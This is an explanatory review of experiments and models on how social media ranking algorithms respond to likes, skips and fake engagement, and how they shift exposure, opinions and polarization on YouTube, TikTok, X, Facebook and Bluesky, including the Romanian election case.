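In 2022 Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, tested YouTube's feedback buttons with 22,722 volunteers (*Does This Button Work?*). A browser extension added a "Stop Recommending" button to videos. According to *The 'You' in YouTube matters very little*, pressing it sent YouTube a different signal depending on the volunteer's group, and sent nothing for a control group. The test compared groups of real people in the same way that other studies compare paired accounts.

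The "Don't recommend channel" signal prevented 43% of unwanted recommendations, and removing a video from the viewing history prevented 29%. The dislike button prevented only 12% and "Not interested" 11%, as Android Central's *Your YouTube dislikes don't really change anything, study finds* also reported. Mozilla called the effect "meager". YouTube replied that the method ignored how its controls work. Whether a button has failed depends on its purpose, since one that blocks a single channel may work as intended and still leave similar videos from other channels in the feed.

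"Not Interested" had a much larger effect in Kaplan and colleagues' experiment on TikTok, but their accounts pressed it on every video they recognised as being about the topic, for 200 videos in a row. Few people are that persistent. The studies also measured different things, so they don't show that TikTok's button works better than YouTube's.

### Fake engagement and Romania's annulled election

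In all of these experiments, an account's signals changed its own feed. None of them tested whether an account's signals also change other people's feeds, as bought likes and coordinated comments are meant to.

Romania's 2024 presidential election is the best-known case in which fake engagement may have changed what a feed showed. Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent whom most polls had put in single digits, won the first round on 24 November. On 4 December, the president declassified intelligence files about Georgescu's TikTok campaign, and two days later the Constitutional Court annulled the election. The files alleged that about 25,000 TikTok accounts had become very active in the two weeks before the vote, and that a supporter had paid $381,000 to TikTok users who promoted Georgescu. Romania's defence council separately accused TikTok of giving Georgescu an advantage by not marking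 his videos as a candidate's, which TikTok denied.

These allegations involve at least three ways to gain exposure. Fake accounts might have distorted the engagement signals the recommender uses. Paid influencers could have reached their own followers without distorting those signals. If TikTok applied its election rules unevenly, Georgescu's videos could have spread further with the same engagement. Many real people also supported him, and their likes would have raised his exposure too.

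The European Commission opened formal proceedings against TikTok in December 2024 over its handling of election risks, including coordinated manipulation of its recommender. *TikTok risks fine worth 6% of global turnover* (2026), an item in a Romanian press digest from 9 October, shows that the company still faced a possible fine under the Digital Services Act. The possible fine doesn't establish whether fake signals raised exposure in 2024. Even a final decision against TikTok might not settle that, because the Commission could find that the company had managed the risk badly without measuring how many extra views the signals produced.

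The declassified files describe accounts, payments and coordination, which are evidence of an attempt to influence the feed. The files don't show how much exposure Georgescu's videos would have had without the fake signals, so we can't tell from them what effect the attempt had. TikTok may also have discounted many of the suspicious likes when it ranked videos.

TikTok's logs could provide a much better answer. Suppose a campaign video gets 10,000 bought likes at noon, and its exposure rises from 2,000 to 20,000 an hour. Over the same period, the exposure of similar videos without bought likes rises from 2,000 to 15,000 an hour. The best estimate is then that the bought likes caused 5,000 of the 18,000 additional exposures an hour. That estimate could be too high if the buyers picked videos that were already about to spread. TikTok could avoid this problem by ranking the same candidate videos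 again without the fake signals, if it kept the necessary data.

### Which signals move feeds

The table gives the clearest experimental results. In the rows marked "fewer", the percentage is a relative change, so a fall from 16% of the feed to 4.75% counts as 70% fewer.

| Platform | Signal | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | Searching for sports betting and watching it | Skipping everything | 44.5% of the feed instead of 1.5% |
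| TikTok | Skipping cooking videos | Watching them | 48% fewer |
| TikTok | "Not Interested" on cooking videos | Skipping them | 70% fewer |
| YouTube | Switching from far-right to centrist videos | Continuing with far-right videos | Far-right videos almost gone from the sidebar after about 30 videos |
| YouTube | "Don't recommend channel" | No signal | 43% fewer unwanted recommendations |
| YouTube | Dislike | No signal | 12% fewer unwanted recommendations |

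The evidence is strongest for watching and skipping, which change feeds quickly on both platforms. The separate effects of likes and follows on TikTok are uncertain because the website experiments may not have delivered those signals. These results can't be extended to X or Facebook, which have different signals and weights.

A feed can follow its users' signals and still favour one political side. Suppose left-wing accounts gain 10 percentage points of matching videos when they watch political content, while right-wing accounts that behave the same way gain 15. An experiment on either group alone would show that the feed responds to signals, but the researcher would have to compare the two effects to find the difference. With the same variation between accounts as in the earlier example, detecting a 5-point effect for one side takes 34 pairs, while detecting a 5-point difference between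 the sides takes about 64 pairs per side. The researcher would also have to check that both sides had similar numbers of videos available, since a shortage on one side could produce the same gap.

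## Measuring what the ranking does to engagement

Experiments with test accounts show that rankings respond to engagement, but ranking an item higher also increases the engagement it gets. If this second effect is large, a platform can't defend its feed by saying that it shows what is popular, and critics can't treat like counts as an independent record of what users enjoy.

### How an early lead grows

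Suppose a page ranks two equally good posts by their likes so far. Every hour, 800 people see the post in first place and 200 see the one below it. Each post gets a like from 5% of the people who see it. Post A starts with three likes from its author's friends, and post B starts with none.

| Hours | Likes on A | Likes on B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 1 | 43 | 10 | 33 |
| 5 | 203 | 50 | 153 |
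| 24 | 963 | 240 | 723 |

If B's author had brought the three friends, B would have won by the same margin. Without them, B would lose even if it were somewhat better than A. In second place, B reaches a quarter as many people as A, so more than 20% of them would have to like it for it to gain likes faster than A.

Both posts have the same engagement rate, so a system that ranks by the predicted chance of a like is less prone to this loop than one that ranks by totals. But people may be more likely to like a post because others already have, in which case the rate depends on the early lead too. Two well-known experiments tested this.

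For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts built a website where 14,341 people could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some visitors saw only the names of the songs and bands. The others entered one of eight separate copies of the site, which also showed how often earlier visitors to that copy had downloaded each song. The download counts in every copy started at zero.

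Where people could see download counts, the top songs took a larger share of the downloads, and different songs won in different copies of the market. One song that ranked 26th among visitors who saw no counts came first in one copy and 40th in another. Quality still mattered. The songs that did best without counts rarely did badly with them, and the worst rarely did well.

The researchers ran the experiment in two forms. In one, the songs appeared in a grid in random order, so the download counts could influence people but the positions could not. In the other, they appeared in a list with the most downloaded at the top. Success was more unequal and harder to predict with the ranked list, so ordering songs by popularity appears to have added to the effect of the counts.

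In a 2008 follow-up, Salganik and Watts reversed the download counts, so that the least popular songs looked like the most popular. Most songs' actual popularity moved toward the false ranking, although the very best songs recovered over time. People also downloaded fewer songs in total.

In *Social Influence Bias* (2013), Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor describe a five-month experiment on a working social news site. The site randomly gave some of 101,281 new comments an up-vote or a down-vote and left the rest alone. A fake up-vote made the first person to see the comment 32% more likely to vote it up and raised its final score by 25% on average. Readers tended to correct the fake down-votes, which had no such lasting effect.

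The fake up-votes were assigned at random, regardless of the comments' quality, so they must have caused the extra approval. Bought likes could likewise change how real people respond. But the effect of one vote on a comment is a poor guide to how many extra views thousands of bought likes could produce on TikTok.

Outsiders can sometimes measure the effect of rank without planting votes. *Personalization, Engagement, and Content Quality on Social Media* uses a sudden jump in the ranking formula for Reddit's politics community. Posts just above and just below the jump should be about equally interesting, but they appear at different ranks. Any difference in how many comments they get is therefore an estimate of the effect of rank on commenting.

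### Turning X's algorithm on and off

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, measured the effect of a whole feed on users. In July 2023 they recruited active American users of X through the polling company YouGov. X let users choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one, which showed posts from accounts they followed, newest first. Of the participants, 76% had been using the algorithmic feed.

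The researchers assigned each person to one of the two feeds at random and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who finished, some had kept their usual setting, and others had switched the algorithm on or off. The table compares those who switched with those who started on the same feed and stayed on it.

| Outcome | Effect of switching the algorithm on | Effect of switching it off |
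|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 points | −1.6 points |
| Gave priority to issues Republicans stress, such as immigration and crime | +4.7 points | +0.9 points |
| Called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 points | −1.0 points |
| Held a negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 points | −0.8 points |
| Followed conservative accounts | +3.7 points | +0.2 points |

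All the effects of switching on are statistically significant, and none of the effects of switching off are. Neither switch changed which party people supported or how hostile they were towards the other party's supporters (affective polarization).

Switching the ranking on raised a combined measure of self-reported engagement by 0.14 standard deviations. Switching it off lowered the measure by about 0.06, which could be chance. The estimates are too imprecise to establish that the two effects differ in size.

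The difference is much clearer for opinions. Switching the ranking on moved a combined index of political attitudes 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Switching it off also moved the index in a conservative direction, by 0.02, with a margin of error of roughly 0.04. This rules out a reversal even a quarter as large as the shift from switching on.

### What the algorithm showed and whom people followed

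To find out what the algorithm changed, Gauthier and colleagues asked participants to run a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in each of their two feeds. Posts in the algorithmic feed had an average of 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed. The medians were 933 and 40, so a few very popular posts don't explain the whole gap. The same algorithm had already shown many of the posts it picked to other users, who then liked them, so the gap doesn't measure how much more people enjoy what the algorithm picks.

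The algorithm made conservative posts about 20% more common and liberal posts about 3% more common. It also cut posts from news organisations by 58%. Liberal news fell from 8.5% of posts to 3.7%, and conservative news from 3.2% to 1.3%. Each lost a little more than half of its share. Because liberal news started with a larger share, a rule that demoted all news equally would still have removed more liberal posts.

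The tilt also doesn't show that anyone at X intended it. The experiment ended about ten months before Musk endorsed Trump, and the researchers point to an earlier study that found the algorithm already favoured right-wing content under Twitter's previous owners. People who switched the algorithm on saw more conservative posts partly because of choices they made afterwards.

The researchers use those choices to explain why switching the algorithm off changed so little. People who switched it on began to follow more conservative accounts, especially those of political activists. By the end, their chronological feeds contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the chronological feeds of people who had never switched. People who switched the algorithm off did not significantly change the kinds of accounts they followed. Follows are an engagement signal, and here the ranking had helped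 to produce them. Those follows then determined what people would see even in a feed that wasn't ranked by engagement.

However, nobody in the experiment switched the algorithm on and later off again. To infer that its effects last, the researchers combined results from two groups who had chosen different feeds before the experiment. People on the chronological feed were slightly older, more educated and more interested in news. Adjusting for these differences didn't change the result, but the groups may also have differed in unmeasured ways, such as how much they like to control what they see.

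The evidence about follows also comes from a small group, because the researchers had lists of followed accounts for only 556 of the people who started on the chronological feed. The shift in opinions came mainly from Republicans and independents. X has replaced its ranking system since 2023, so the size and direction of the effects may have changed.

### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

Andrew Guess and colleagues (2023) ran an earlier experiment with Meta during the 2020 US election, described in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* They moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the usual algorithmic feed to a chronological one for three months. The users spent much less time on both platforms and were less active there. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, but their political knowledge,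 polarization and other key attitudes did not change significantly.

The drop in activity fits a wider pattern. Cunningham's *Ranking by Engagement* reports that in platforms' experiments, people with engagement-ranked feeds consistently spend more time on the service and are more likely to keep using it than people with chronological feeds. So an auditor should expect fewer likes from a chronological feed even if it contains the same posts.

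The political results are less contradictory than they look. Switching the algorithm off had no detectable political effect on Facebook, Instagram or X, and neither experiment found an effect on affective polarization. On X, switching the algorithm on did change opinions about current events, but the study of Meta's platforms didn't test that because it only switched the algorithm off.

The feed that Guess and colleagues used for comparison is also a problem, because Facebook made temporary emergency changes to its algorithm after the election to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) objected in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that the study didn't account for these changes. If the changes worked, the ordinary feed contained less misinformation than usual, which would make the chronological feed look worse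 by comparison. The objection applies most strongly to the findings about what people saw. It doesn't show that their attitudes would have changed if Facebook had not changed its algorithm.

Gauthier and colleagues worked without X's help, so the company had no say in the study's design. But X could have changed its algorithm during the seven weeks without the researchers knowing.

### Reordering hostile posts

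Switching a whole feed changes many things at once. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed only the position of hostile political posts on X. Their browser extension intercepted each participant's feed and sent it to a language model, which checked political posts for eight features, such as support for political violence or opposition to working with the other party. A post with at least four counted as hostile.

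The experiment ran for ten days in the summer of 2024 with 1,256 Democrats and Republicans. Nothing changed for the first three days. For the next seven, one group had hostile posts moved far down their feeds, and another had extra hostile posts inserted. Each group had its own control group with an unaltered feed. The preprint, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, gives these results:

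| Measure | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Change in exposure to hostile posts | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth towards the other party afterwards, on a 100-point scale | +2.1 | −2.5 |
| Anger while using the feed, on a 100-point scale | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| Sadness while using the feed, on a 100-point scale | −3.7 | +4.4 |

The researchers compare the change in warmth to about three years of the long-term rise in hostility between the parties. The change was similar for Democrats and Republicans. They found no effect on emotions in the survey after the experiment, so the anger and sadness probably faded quickly. They measured warmth only a day after the experiment ended, so it isn't known how long that change lasted.

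The effect on engagement is less certain. The preprint found no significant change in likes, reposts or time spent on X. *Science* published the final version in November 2025. According to ScienceBlog's *Algorithms Can Pull Us Apart*, it found that people shown fewer hostile posts spent somewhat less time on X and saw and liked fewer posts, but engaged with a slightly higher share of what they saw. The Decoder also reports less time on X and fewer likes.

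The people shown fewer hostile posts could like a larger share of posts and still give fewer likes in total, because they saw fewer posts. But in the preprint, this group liked a smaller share of posts than its control group (4.2% against 5.0%), although the difference could have been chance. Since the direction changed between versions, the effect on the rate of liking is probably small, whether positive or negative.

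In a third experiment, researchers wrote the ranking themselves, which the open design of the social network Bluesky allows. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes how a team led by William Brady gave each of 2,000 American users one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election. One feed ranked posts by predicted engagement, one was chronological, and one ranked toxic posts and posts from very frequent posters lower.

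The engagement feed showed about 37% more moral outrage and political content than the chronological feed before the election, and nearly 80% more after it. Users given the engagement feed came to see their network as more hostile to the other party, but they did not post, like or share significantly more or less than the other groups. A feed can therefore select for engagement and change what people see without making them noticeably more active. These results may not hold on other platforms, because Bluesky's users lean left and a large company's feed may predict engagement better than the researchers' version did.

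### When likes and shares count for more

None of these experiments followed the whole loop, in which reactions change the ranking and the new ranking changes later reactions. Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio (2025), in *Ranking for Engagement*, built a mathematical model of it. In the model, people want to know some fact, such as how much good a vaccine does. Each person starts with a rough idea of the answer, and each news item gives another estimate. Both cluster around the truth. People then arrive one at a time:

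1. The person sees a ranked list. Among items that take the same side, each step up the list multiplies the chance of a click by a fixed number between 1 and 2.
2. Before clicking, the person can tell only which side an item takes. Most people prefer their own side.
3. After reading the item, the person may like or share it, but only if its estimate is close to their own. People with more extreme views do this more often.
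4. A click adds 1 to the item's popularity. A click followed by a like or share adds 1 + η, where η (the Greek letter eta) is the extra weight the platform gives to likes and shares.
5. The platform sorts the list by popularity, and the next person arrives.

The third step has the largest effect on the results. In the simplest version of the model, someone exactly in the middle never likes or shares anything. Someone one standard deviation from the middle has a 39% chance of belonging to the group that likes or shares things, and at two standard deviations the chance is 86%.

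After many people have passed through, clicks on items with estimate *y* are roughly proportional to

(1 + η × h(y)) × f(y)

where f(y) is how common such items are and h(y) is how often people would like or share one if the ranking had no influence. Suppose h is 0.05 for a moderate item and 0.15 for a more extreme one. If η is 0, each item gets the same weight. If η is 20, the moderate item's weight is 1 + 1 = 2 and the extreme item's is 1 + 3 = 4, so the extreme item gets twice as many clicks. The formula relies on an approximation for how popularity affects average rank, which the researchers checked by simulation.

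In the simulations, raising η from 0 to 100 increased the average distance between the truth and what people read from 2.4 to 3.6, and the gap between what the two sides read from 1.8 to 2.8. Engagement also grew, so a platform that wants more of it has a reason to raise η, even if nobody there wants to promote extreme views.

These results depend on who likes and shares. If moderates like and share as often as everyone else, raising η instead draws readers towards the truth. Germano and colleagues support their assumption that moderates do so less often with data from Facebook, where people with strong political views share a disproportionate amount of political news. The same data show no such pattern for sport or entertainment, so the model predicts harm mainly for politics. The model also assumes that the truth lies in the middle of the range of opinion, which makes extreme items inaccurate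 by definition. That assumption would not hold on a question where most people are wrong.

Facebook decided in January 2018 to give more weight to comments, shares and reactions, and the researchers used this change to test the prediction on real people. In Italy, they took 26,558 survey responses and compared people who used the internet to form political opinions with people who didn't. After the change, the first group became 4.6 percentage points more likely, relative to the second, to place themselves outside the political centre. In the United States, they compared Facebook users with users of other social media. The share who called themselves very liberal or very conservative rose by 4 to 7 points more among Facebook users, depending on the adjustments.

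This evidence fits the model but is indirect. The Italian survey didn't ask about Facebook. Italy also held a general election in March 2018, which could have affected the results, although leaving out January to March made the estimates larger. Facebook's change also reduced the weight of reactions from people who weren't friends, so likes and shares may not have been the cause. The paper also overstates the rise in Italians' hostility towards other parties, giving it as about 0.9 of a standard deviation when the numbers in its table work out to about 0.12. The surveys measured opinions, so they can't show whether extreme items rose in the ranking and drew more clicks, as the model predicts.

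### What people choose to post

Germano and colleagues also suggest that the 2020 experiment might have missed a real effect because it changed the feeds of only a small share of users, while everyone else kept the algorithmic feed.

In a November commentary, *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, Clementson (2026) argues that rankings spread some messages more than others, and that people who post learn which ones spread. In Clementson's view, this changes over time what is available for anyone to see, including people whose own feeds aren't ranked by engagement.

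Suppose the rewards lead political writers to make 30% of their posts hostile instead of 20%, and an experiment then gives half its participants a chronological feed. Both halves still get posts from the same writers, so the increase affects both and comparing them can't detect it. This would explain how a ranking could have little effect on any one reader in a few months and still change public debate.

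The evidence for the argument is incomplete. *Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning* reports four studies with 7,295 people on a simulated social network. Engagement ranking filled feeds with moral and emotional political posts, and participants then overestimated how normal such posts were. That overestimate was linked to a stronger intention to write them. But these were intentions on a simulated network, and in the Bluesky experiment people's actual posting didn't change significantly.

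The Bluesky result doesn't refute Clementson, though. The experiment changed what people read, so it tested whether they imitate their feeds. Clementson's argument is mostly about the reward of having more people see your posts, which the experiment didn't directly change.

*How Do Content Producers Respond to Engagement on Social Media Platforms?* (Mummalaneni, Yoganarasimhan and Pathak, 2024) reports a field experiment in which Twitter deliberately showed some users' posts to more people. Those posts got more engagement on average, which is direct evidence that exposure produces engagement. The users' later behaviour varied widely.

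In a newer version of the study, Mummalaneni et al. (2026) report that, by a standard estimate, each additional reaction led people to spend more time on Twitter over the next two weeks. They warn that this estimate assumes everyone values engagement equally, which is unlikely. It also measures only time on Twitter, not changes in what people write about or how angrily they write.

A platform could test whether its ranking affects what people post by changing the ranking for whole communities at random and comparing what their members post over the following months. Without such a test, an auditor can't treat the supply of posts as a neutral baseline, because even a sample collected without using the feed contains posts by people who have learned what the ranking rewards.

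## Checking whether engagement shows what users want

A feed could respond perfectly to its users' likes, replies and viewing time and still fill up with posts they would rather not see, because those signals may not reflect what users want. Economists call a preference inferred from behavior a revealed preference, and one that a person reports a stated preference. Engagement is a fair substitute for what people want if the two usually agree. When they disagree, someone has to decide which to believe, and there are good reasons to doubt both.

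### Behaviour and survey answers

The case for trusting behaviour is that people act on what they care about. Someone who watches an hour of cooking videos every evening presumably gets something out of them. In surveys, people can give answers that make them look good. A man may tell an interviewer that he wants more foreign news, then skip every report about it. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) point out in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* that economists have traditionally favoured revealed preferences over stated ones. Stated preferences may not predict behaviour, and people sometimes give the answer they think a researcher wants.

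The argument against treating engagement as a sign of what users want is that people also act from impulse, anger and habit. In interviews for *Algorithmic recommendation and adolescent mental health*, young people described engaging with posts out of curiosity, concern, disagreement or a wish to support someone, and then getting more posts like them. They couldn't see how the platforms had used those reactions, but their accounts show that people can click on the same post for many different reasons.

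People also can't use their behaviour to show a preference about something they can't see. *The Missing Link* gives the example of a reader who wants fact-checked information but can't choose it because nothing in the feed shows which posts have been checked. The same source reports that friends and followed accounts now supply only 7% of content on Instagram and 17% on Facebook. Following an account is one of the more deliberate ways to tell a platform what you want, but it now determines little of what people see on these two platforms.

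### A user with two sides

Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan express the argument about impulse mathematically in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022). In their model, a user has an impulsive side, which reacts to the next item without thinking ahead, and a reflective side, which weighs the feed against other uses of the time and decides whether to open the app. But once the user is scrolling, a tempting item keeps them there even if the reflective side wants to stop.

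In a simplified version, the reflective side stays interested after each item with probability q, so it gets an average of 1/(1 − q) worthwhile items. After that, each new item tempts the impulsive side with probability p, which adds an average of p/(1 − p) items that the reflective side doesn't value at all. If a worthwhile item is worth v and the time for any item costs c, the session is worth

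v × 1/(1 − q) − c × [1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)]

Here are three invented feeds, with v = 3 and c = 1.

| Feed | p | Worthwhile items | Items scrolled on impulse | Total items | Value of the session |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 10 | 1 | 11 | 19 |
| B | 0.95 | 10 | 19 | 29 | 1 |
| C | 0.50 | 28 | 1 | 29 | 55 |

The user scrolls more than twice as long on feed B as on feed A but gets almost nothing out of it. The user spends exactly as long on feed C as on feed B, but does so because feed C has more worth seeing. A platform that measures only time can't distinguish feed B from feed C.

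If engineers make feed B slightly more tempting, so that p rises to 0.96, the average session grows to 34 items and its value falls to −4. A user who can foresee this will stop opening the app. Engagement could therefore rise during a short experiment just before the platform starts losing users, which is a reason to pay more attention to whether users come back than to how long they stay. In an earlier version of their paper, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) describe a recommender that uses the timing of return visits to estimate whether its recommendations had lasting value.

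The model proves that time and value can come apart, but not that they often do. That takes data from real users.

### Asking people about their own feeds

Milli and colleagues collected such data from 806 American Twitter users between 11 and 27 February 2023. A browser extension saved the first ten posts that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person, hiding them while it did so. The researchers also fetched the ten latest posts from accounts the person followed. They mixed the two sets in random order and asked each person questions about every post, including whether they wanted to see posts like it on Twitter.

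Earlier studies had compared Twitter's ranked feed with a chronological one and found more emotional posts in the ranked feed. They did not show whether users wanted those posts. Someone might follow a politician and prefer the angriest tenth of the politician's posts, but Twitter gave them no way to follow only those. Asking users about each post separately tests whether they want the posts the ranking favors.

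The table gives the differences between Twitter's ranking and the chronological feed in standard deviations. All of them are statistically significant.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author, all posts | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by the author, political posts | +0.75 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the author's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
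| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
| Reader's view of the other political side | −0.17 |
| Reader's view of their own side | +0.08 |
| Reader wants such posts, all posts | +0.06 |
| Reader wants such posts, political posts | −0.18 |

If the scores follow a bell curve, a random political post from Twitter's ranking would be angrier than a random one from the chronological feed about 70% of the time, which is a large difference. A reader would prefer the chronological feed's political post about 55% of the time, which is a modest one.

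Even so, the ratings count against treating engagement as preference. Twitter's internal experiments had shown that people spend more time on the service with the ranked feed. If that extra time reflected what they wanted, they should have rated the ranked posts clearly higher, but they rated them only slightly higher overall and rated the ranked political posts lower.

Part of the reason may be unrelated to engagement. The chronological feed contained only accounts people followed, while Twitter's ranking also drew on strangers' posts, and people may care less for strangers' politics. The study period also included the days when Twitter reportedly multiplied the scores of Elon Musk's posts by 1,000, which may have skewed the results. The participants were younger than Twitter users in a national election survey, and 56% were Democrats, compared with 43% in that survey.

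### What a feed based on the answers would show

The researchers then used the answers to build a different feed. They scored each of a person's roughly 20 posts 1 if the person wanted posts like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they didn't want posts like it. The ten highest-scoring posts made up the new feed, with ties broken at random.

Posts in this feed expressed less anger, sadness and anxiety than those in Twitter's feed, and more happiness. They were also less partisan and less hostile toward either political side. But nearly all of the drop in partisanship came from removing posts by the reader's political opponents, and nearly all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in Twitter's feed. The two feeds didn't differ significantly in how readers felt about each side after reading the posts.

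When asked what they want to see, people may choose a more comfortable feed rather than a fairer one. But an earlier study of Facebook by Amanda Agan and colleagues found that, for race and religion, ranking by engagement showed people more of their own group than ranking by stated preference did. Milli and colleagues suggest that people may favour their own political side deliberately, not just by reflex.

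The test had only about 20 posts per person to choose from, and Twitter's ranking had picked about half of them. A polite post from a political opponent might have scored well if the pool had contained one. Choosing the least hostile posts among those a reader rates equally may also help. Suppose someone wants seven of the 20 posts, is indifferent to eight and rejects five. A ten-post feed needs three of the eight, and choosing the least hostile three makes the feed no worse by the reader's own ratings. When the researchers broke ties this way, hostile content fell sharply and the feed didn't tilt further towards the reader's own side.

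### Values in conflict with the feed

*Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared feeds with people's general values instead of their opinions of single posts. The study recruited 715 American users of X in September and October 2024, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. Participants filled in a standard questionnaire on 19 values, such as tradition, caring and protecting nature. A browser extension saved their "For You" and "Following" feeds, and a language model trained on human judgements identified the values each post expressed.

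To avoid the problem of strangers' posts, the researchers considered only posts from accounts a person followed. They estimated how much each value raised or lowered a post's chance of reaching the "For You" feed, and compared the order of those effects with each person's ranking of their own values. For this they used a rank correlation, which is 1 if two orders are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

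The table below uses four groups of values instead of 19 to make the calculation easier to follow. The second column gives the actual order in which X's ranking favoured the groups, but the two users are invented. "Conservation" here means tradition, rules and security, not nature.

| Group of values | Order in X's ranking | First user's order | Second user's order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservation | 1 | 3 | 1 |
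| Openness to change | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Self-enhancement (success, power) | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Self-transcendence (caring, nature) | 4 | 1 | 2 |

The correlation is 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where *n* is the number of items and *d* is the difference between an item's two ranks. The first user's squared differences add up to 14, which gives 1 − 84/60, or −0.4. The second user's add up to 6, which gives +0.4.

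Among the real participants, the values in posts from accounts they followed matched their own moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.30. The values that X's ranking favoured had an average correlation of −0.15 with theirs, with a margin of error of only about 0.02. People had chosen accounts that broadly shared their values, but the ranking slightly favoured posts that fitted those values less well.

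The correlation was also more negative for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04). When the team repeated the study, the correlations were −0.20 for Democrats and +0.04 for Republicans, so the difference between the parties appeared again but the conflict with Republicans' values did not.

### Likes, reposts and replies

To find out why the ranking leaned this way, Epstein and colleagues recorded what participants did in the 24 hours after their feeds were saved.

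| Correlation with people's own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts they reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts they liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts they replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People mostly liked and reposted posts that fit their values. Their replies had almost no relationship to their values, though Democrats replied slightly more to posts that conflicted with theirs. The researchers suggest a loop in which Democrats argue with posts they object to, X treats those replies as interest, and it then shows them more such posts. X's 2023 code gave a predicted reply 27 times the weight of a predicted like, so a few angry replies could have had a large effect.

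*Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), Stanford HAI's summary of the study, overstates this by reporting that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. In the paper, this is true at most of Democrats' replies.

The evidence about replies is also thin. The researchers had 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people, but only about 65 of these (6.8%) were replies, split between two parties. They say their findings are consistent with the loop, but that it still needs to be tested with an experiment.

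The party gap could have arisen without the loop. X treated the two invented users the same way, which suited only one of them. If the ranking favours posts about tradition and security for everybody, it will conflict more with Democrats' values even if it has learned nothing from their replies. The paper contains some evidence for this, because the posts with the most likes, reposts and replies from all of X matched Republicans' values better than Democrats'. A model that learned from everyone's behaviour could have come to favour such posts.

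For both parties, people's own likes and reposts also matched their values better than these public totals did. An auditor who uses public counts to represent what a particular group wants therefore has a worse measure than the platform does.

X has since changed how it treats replies. Nikita Bier, the former head of product who blamed the reply predictor for ragebait, said in the same August 2026 post that the company had known angry replies were bringing people more of the same content. Bier, quoted by 404 Media, said X had given the reply predictor "a 15x boost if it’s a friend’s post" the month before, and that this cut ragebait roughly tenfold. The code X released that August favours friends, but it adds 15 to the weight of a reply instead of multiplying it by 15. Bier gave no data for the fall in ragebait, and the study's figures describe the feed in 2024, before this change.

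### Feeds with less toxic content

If people don't want hostile posts, removing some should leave them at least as satisfied. The 2024 Bluesky experiment tested this. Northwestern University reports that the feed designed to limit extreme users consistently showed less toxic content and moral outrage than the feed ranked by engagement. After the election, people with the redesigned feed said they enjoyed Bluesky more than those with the engagement feed did.

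Northwestern University's accounts disagree about how the redesigned feed worked. In the university's account, the algorithm directly ranked toxic posts lower. *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026), from its business school's Kellogg Insight, describes a ranking that only reduced the influence of extreme users and made no decisions about content. If the ranking did target toxic posts, the drop in toxicity would be unsurprising. The disagreement matters less for the finding about enjoyment.

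Kellogg Insight adds that hardly anyone in the experiment engaged with toxic posts. Small groups wrote and reacted to most of them, and a ranking system that learned from those reactions showed the posts to everyone else. Suppose 1,000 people see an insulting post, 30 enjoy the fight and reply, and the other 970 scroll past with mild distaste. A friendlier post gets ten replies and mildly pleases everyone who sees it. A system that ranks by replies will put the insulting post first, even though 97% of the people who saw it didn't want it. A system that predicted each person's reactions well would show it only to the 30, but prediction is imperfect, especially for people who rarely react to anything.

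A field experiment found that toxic content holds attention. One of the researchers describes the experiment in ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication. For six weeks in the summer of 2022, a browser extension hid toxic posts and comments on Facebook, X and YouTube from some of its 742 users. It hid anything that a model predicted at least two in ten people would find rude, disrespectful or unreasonable. A combined measure of engagement across the three platforms fell slightly, by 0.054 standard deviations. The effect was largest on Facebook, where people spent about 9% less time a day. They spent some of that time on other services, such as Reddit, instead.

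The team ran a second experiment with 4,120 people because the 9% could mean either that people missed the toxic posts or that they were glad to be free of them. Participants saw posts of varying toxicity and could click to open the comments. The researchers then asked how much they would want to be paid for a future task that involved reading similar posts. Those who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to open the comments. But judging by the pay they asked for, only some of the toxic posts left them worse off.

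Asking people what they would charge to read more of something is a useful middle way between measuring their clicks and asking their opinions. Someone who clicks on a fight and then demands extra pay to read another one has been drawn in by something they would rather avoid. The results were mixed, so they don't support a rule that toxic engagement is always unwanted, but they do show that a rise in clicks can't be treated as a rise in satisfaction.

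### What people say about algorithms in general

YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm* reports that in a 2026 poll, 46% of Americans preferred chronological feeds and 26% preferred algorithmic ones. But among the heaviest social media users, 44% preferred algorithmic feeds and 38% preferred chronological ones.
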